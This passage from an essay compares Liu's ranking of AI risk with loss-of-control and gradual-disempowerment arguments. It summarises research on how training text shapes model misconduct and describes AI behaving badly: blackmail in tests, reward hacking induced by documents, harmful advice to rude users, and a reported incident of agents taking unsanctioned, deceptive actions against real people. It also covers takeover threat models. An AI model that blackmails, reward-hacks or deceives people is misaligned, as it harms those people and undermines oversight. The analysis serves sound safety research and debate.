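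The researchers then trained models on new stories about admirable AIs. Adding about 12,000 of these to other training documents reduced misconduct by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. A large mix of stories and documents about Claude's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. These results show that good stories can help, but not that science fiction caused the blackmail, because the researchers never removed it from the training data to see whether the blackmail stopped. A small collection of conversations in which the AI advises a user on an ethical dilemma worked better than the stories, cutting misconduct from 22 to about 1 percent on a similar set of tests.

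The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the test that includes blackmail. The first of those scores are weaker evidence of good behavior than the later ones. Kutasov and colleagues explain that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

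Tice, Radmard and colleagues came closer to running the missing experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained small models from scratch that differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. One got ordinary web text. Another got the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000. Others got ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents in which AIs behaved badly or well, or got such documents only at the end. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with a choice between a good and a bad action. The table shows how often the models chose the bad one, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

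| What the model read about AI | Bad choices before post-training | Bad choices after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Ordinary text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 31% |
| Added documents on badly behaved AI, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Added documents on badly behaved AI, only at the end | 74% | 46% |
| Added documents on well-behaved AI, throughout | 9% | 13% |

Training on text about AI clearly changed the models' choices. Bad examples did lasting harm only when they were introduced late in training. Oddly, models trained on them throughout ended up behaving better than models trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can correct a habit more easily when the model already represents it clearly.

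The results are weaker evidence about fiction. The filter removed news and safety research along with the novels, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing fiction alone. Tice and colleagues also tried training on stories with virtuous AIs, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these worked much less well than the synthetic documents. They suggest this is because most of the text in fiction is plot and scenery. The synthetic documents also resembled many of the test questions, which gave them an advantage.

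An earlier, preliminary Anthropic experiment gave similar results. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a model on documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking (scoring well on a task while defeating its purpose) but contained no demonstrations of it. The model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.1 to 7.2 percent, and documents with the opposite message lowered it to 2.9 percent. Ordinary post-training removed the worst effects.

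Stories can affect a model's behavior without mentioning AI. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model then gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Models also learned most from characters who resembled the models themselves. When helpful and dismissive characters had different odd habits, the model picked up the helpful character's habit about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive character's about 10 percent. If this holds for famous fiction, HAL should be a worse influence than the Terminator, because he is courteous and useful before he turns on the crew, but nobody seems to have tested this.

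These effects can also be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose crews for trading ships. They first trained a model on a huge set of documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, then on examples where the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the second stage with 2 percent of the examples changed to favour profit, the figure fell to 13 percent, though in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before. If so small a change late in training can undo the effect of so many documents, the old robot stories probably matter less than the examples developers choose for the end of training.

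## Where Liu and the existential-risk argument agree and differ

Liu accepts that an existential threat from AI is possible but disputes how high it should rank. In his clearest statement on the subject, he told DataCamp in July 2025 that such a threat is "not an out there idea" and that a system able to think might be impossible to control. But he called alignment "one step removed" from the nearer crisis, which is how to align humans with other humans.

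Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, partly agrees with him. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Bourgon described a hierarchy of challenges. Developers would have to give a system the goals they intend and verify that it has them. They would also need to know which goals to give it. Even then, somebody would have to decide who directs the system, and Bourgon doesn't think we know whom to trust with that. Konstantinou worries most about this last problem. He fears that alignment will succeed and very powerful systems will serve a few executives, investors and military leaders.

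Bourgon also gives some of the best evidence for Liu's ranking. He recalls that at Davos Demis Hassabis said he would like to go more slowly but that it wouldn't help to stop alone, and that Dario Amodei said China was not going to stop. If these men are right about their rivals, people are building a technology they consider dangerous because they can't agree to wait.

Still, Liu's ranking needs more argument than he gave it. People have failed to align with one another throughout history, so work on aligning machines can't wait until they succeed. The nearer danger also shouldn't always come first, because a danger twenty years away is already urgent if its remedy takes twenty years to develop.

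### Whether a dangerous machine needs a will

Liu told ChinaTalk that he finds language models strange because their intelligence is "completely divorced from consciousness, from will, from intention". He thinks it makes no sense to deny intelligence to something that can write essays and pass the bar exam, but he sees no mind behind those abilities. He drew no conclusion about safety from this, but a reader could easily conclude that such a machine is safe, since it has no desires and so seems to have no reason to turn against people.

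That reasoning works against takeover stories but not against the loss-of-control argument, which depends on something like intention, not on consciousness. A system pursues a goal, in the relevant sense, if it chooses actions according to whether they bring about some result and tries another route when one is blocked. A chess program does this without feeling anything. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the point in 1960, when he warned that people who start a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure they gave it the right purpose.

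The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a July 2026 test, run with some safeguards switched off, in which AI agents took unsanctioned and sometimes deceptive action against real people and organisations to complete a task. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and investigators found no resulting harm. Whether the agents wanted anything made no difference to the people they targeted. The incident is good evidence that current training doesn't reliably rule out harmful methods, but much weaker evidence that AI will acquire harmful aims of its own, because these agents were pursuing a task that people had set.

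Liu does expect conscious machines eventually. In the South China Morning Post interview that The Star reprinted, he said that someone who figured out how human consciousness works could probably recreate it on other hardware. In Borealism, he wondered whether such minds would have emotions as far beyond ours as a shark's electrical sense is beyond our senses, and said he would love to learn from them. When Lee asked whether Robocop or the Terminator would win a fight, Liu said he was an optimist and imagined them bonding over art.

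Liu's remarks about aliens are less reassuring. He told the South China Morning Post that minds understand each other through shared history, which is why people understand dogs better than turtles, and that understanding an alien with no shared history would be almost impossible. A conscious machine that never evolved might be a little like that alien, and it is hard to align a mind that nobody understands. Liu could reply that a model trained on human writing does share some of our history, since he suggested in the same interview that language models pick up an echo of human intention from that writing. This is a reasonable hope for today's models, but developers train them on much else afterwards, and a small amount of late training can change how a model acts.

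### How far present methods will go

On Manifold in February 2025, Liu predicted that large language models would plateau. He said people have always compared the mind to their latest invention, including telegraph networks, analogue computers and rule-following programs, and he thought language models were the newest example. In Borealism, he said artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, was unlikely to arrive soon, and certainly not from the kind of generative AI companies were building.

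The history gives good reason to doubt that the brain works like a language model, but little reason to expect language models to stop improving, since a machine can outperform people without working the way they do. Liu had reason to be cautious about predicting limits too. He told Hsu that when he was in college, people laughed at the idea of building AI by training neural networks on huge amounts of data, and that the approach's success since then was shocking.

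Mathematical results in 2026 were strong evidence against his prediction. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (October 2026) published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension, whereas human mathematicians had proved it in three dimensions only the year before.

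Liu could say that these systems are no longer plain language models, because developers also reward them for reaching correct answers. His prediction may then be correct as worded, but the loss-of-control argument is about what AI can do, regardless of whether it counts as a language model.

A better objection is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. A model can practise on problems with definite answers, but nobody can mark a diplomatic negotiation or a business strategy in the same way. Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal raised a different doubt in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems but said that the real goal is understanding. Liu similarly told ChinaTalk that language models can be intelligent but never wise, because they know the world only through language and everything that matters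 lies beyond it. He may be right, but that is no reason to worry less about controlling AI, since a system that is extremely capable and not at all wise is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

Liu had become less certain by November 2025. He told the South China Morning Post that language models "as currently architected" can't make entirely new leaps, but that AI might one day do so. He already considered many of its insights into protein folding original. He told Lee that people needed a clearer understanding of what the models could do, especially in scientific research. If he ranked existential risk second partly because it seemed far away, the results of 2026 are a reason to think it is closer. He didn't return to the ranking in his ChinaTalk interview that May.

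### Losing influence slowly

Some critics treat bad institutions and dangerous machines as competing concerns. Konstantinou cites the science writer Adam Becker, who thinks that talk of existential risk distracts from more mundane and more serious threats. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis combines the two concerns.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't run without them. A government that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them reasonably content. That reason weakens if AI does the work better and more cheaply. AI could also give the government far more influence over what citizens believe, making it harder for them to organize. None of this requires a machine to rebel. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become permanent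 and even end in extinction, because people need a great deal of land, energy and food that more powerful systems might put to other uses.

Liu's scripted call centre could be an early stage of this process. Liu is mostly concerned with what the script does to the staff, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with how everyone's bargaining power changes afterwards. Ford's original assembly line shows why bargaining power matters. After Ford introduced it in 1913, workers left so quickly that annual turnover reached about 370 percent, and in January 1914 the company roughly doubled their pay, to five dollars a day. Ford had turned its workers into parts of a machine, but they still had bargaining power because the company needed their labour.

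The two accounts differ about who is in charge at the end. Liu told ChinaTalk that capitalism standardizes people "for purposes of money and control and power", so presumably someone still profits. In gradual disempowerment, even executives and officials hand their decisions to AI, because rivals who do so will be faster. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that competition would push people this way even if each of them had a perfectly aligned AI. Liu's definition of technology fits this case poorly, because human minds would have started the process but the result would express whatever competition rewards, and perhaps nothing that any person wanted.

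*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes a possible intermediate step. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If the humans in those teams let the assistant's values replace their own, and the teams still outcompete people working alone, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values, even as humans continue to sign it. The study adds that deferring to an AI is not harmful in itself. But the hidden reliance on AI that Liu complains about would make this drift harder to notice.

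*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts an outcome as an existential catastrophe if people have lost all meaningful influence over civilization's direction and have permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it. People could be numerous and rich and still meet both conditions. The paper rates influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but a low score describes only people's influence at the time of measurement. A scripted call centre doesn't meet the conditions, because its staff can leave, join a union or vote for a different government. So most of what Liu describes is not an existential catastrophe, although it could become part of one if people lost those options.

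Wiblin raised one economic objection to the hypothesis with Duvenaud. If people own all the AIs, the profits still go to people, so it isn't obvious that anyone loses income. This is true of people who own shares, but others would depend on the government to tax the owners and pass the money on. Even an owner's claim is only as secure as the law that protects it, and under the hypothesis, the people who make and enforce the law would need both groups less.

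In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He points out that every feedback loop in Kulveit's account makes things worse, whereas people interpret what is happening to them and act on it, sometimes before it happens. Depositors, for example, can ruin a healthy bank because they expect it to fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. Like Liu, he denies that technology follows a fixed path, and he borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

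Jedlička is right that a long decline without a fight is hard to believe. The same criticism applies to Liu's claim that people will "inevitably" find new ways to mechanize each other. But people usually resist by withholding something others need, such as their labour or their taxes, and AI would make these less valuable. Jedlička gives a good reason to expect a struggle but less reason to think people would win it.

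The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* contradicts Liu's ranking. It argues that slow institutional harms can wait because they will become easier to understand as they develop, and people can respond to them then, with help from AI if it is aligned. On this view, the risk of a sudden takeover by AI, or by a small group using it, needs work now because the takeover might not become apparent until it is too late. The post also argues that giving some decisions to aligned AI could increase people's control over events, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent.

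This argument is convincing only if slow harms are always reversible. Liu's account of surveillance suggests that some aren't, because no single step toward it gave people much reason to stop.

### Experiment or restraint

The South China Morning Post asked Liu whether people should experiment with AI rather than worry about it, and he answered, "Absolutely." He said it was "a very strange attitude" to believe that all AI is inherently bad and that the most important thing is to stop it. They were discussing art, and he thought the worst thing people could do was kill a new medium before anyone had developed it. His warning to Lee against premature policy was broader and covered debates that included human labour and the environment. He said nobody should push too hard for consensus on any of them yet.

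Experimenting is good advice for an art form, because a bad film does little harm and the next director can learn from it. But trial and error works only if people survive their errors. Nick Bostrom made this objection in *Existential Risks* (2002), arguing that humanity can't learn to handle existential risks from experience because it wouldn't recover from the first serious failure.

Bourgon wants an international halt, but a different kind from the one Liu finds strange. It would apply to increasingly capable general systems and leave alone current chatbots, self-driving cars and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system. His institute has drafted an agreement that would start with the United States and China. It would ban training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations and monitor training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to register any connected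 cluster with the computing power of at least 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Companies already exceed the upper limit, and Bourgon says his colleagues set it low because better algorithms keep getting more out of the same computation. He thinks enforcement is feasible while one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the chips.

He is less certain of disaster than Yudkowsky and Soares. On some days he puts the chance at 75 percent or more and on others at perhaps 25 percent, and he considers either figure unacceptable. He also says it troubles him that a halt would delay AI's benefits.

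Liu and Bourgon both start from the fact that nobody understands very well how these systems work. Liu concludes that governments shouldn't make policy too early, while Bourgon concludes that companies shouldn't build too early. The choice between them depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether it could be undone. A later government can repeal a bad law, although some people may die in the meantime of diseases that AI could have helped to cure, but nobody could undo a permanent loss of control. This favours restraint on the most capable systems, provided that the chance of losing control isn't tiny, but it has no bearing on whether artists should experiment.

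A halt would be hard to enforce. Konstantinou points out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, which means that much more efficient AI must be possible, and a dangerous system might eventually fit in a small data centre that inspectors would never find. Preventing that could require surveillance of almost everyone. Yudkowsky has argued that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centres, even at the risk of war with a nuclear power. Liu could object to this much more strongly than to a ban on AI art, since an authority with such powers would be a frightening example of the institutions he distrusts. A halt might still be worthwhile because it would give people more time, but it would become harder to enforce and more intrusive the longer it lasted.

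*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, takes a position between the two. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think that changes in people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones, which is a reason not to infer too much from its performance in mathematics. They want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

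This approach emphasises institutions, as Liu does, but it also proposes policy, which he is reluctant to do. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its software fails is useful whatever AI turns out to be capable of, so the reform can begin before researchers settle that question. Resilience is a weaker answer to Bourgon, because it helps a society recover from a disaster and he is worried about one that nobody survives. If competition punishes slow-moving organisations, as Duvenaud argues, they may also provide less protection than Kapoor and colleagues expect.
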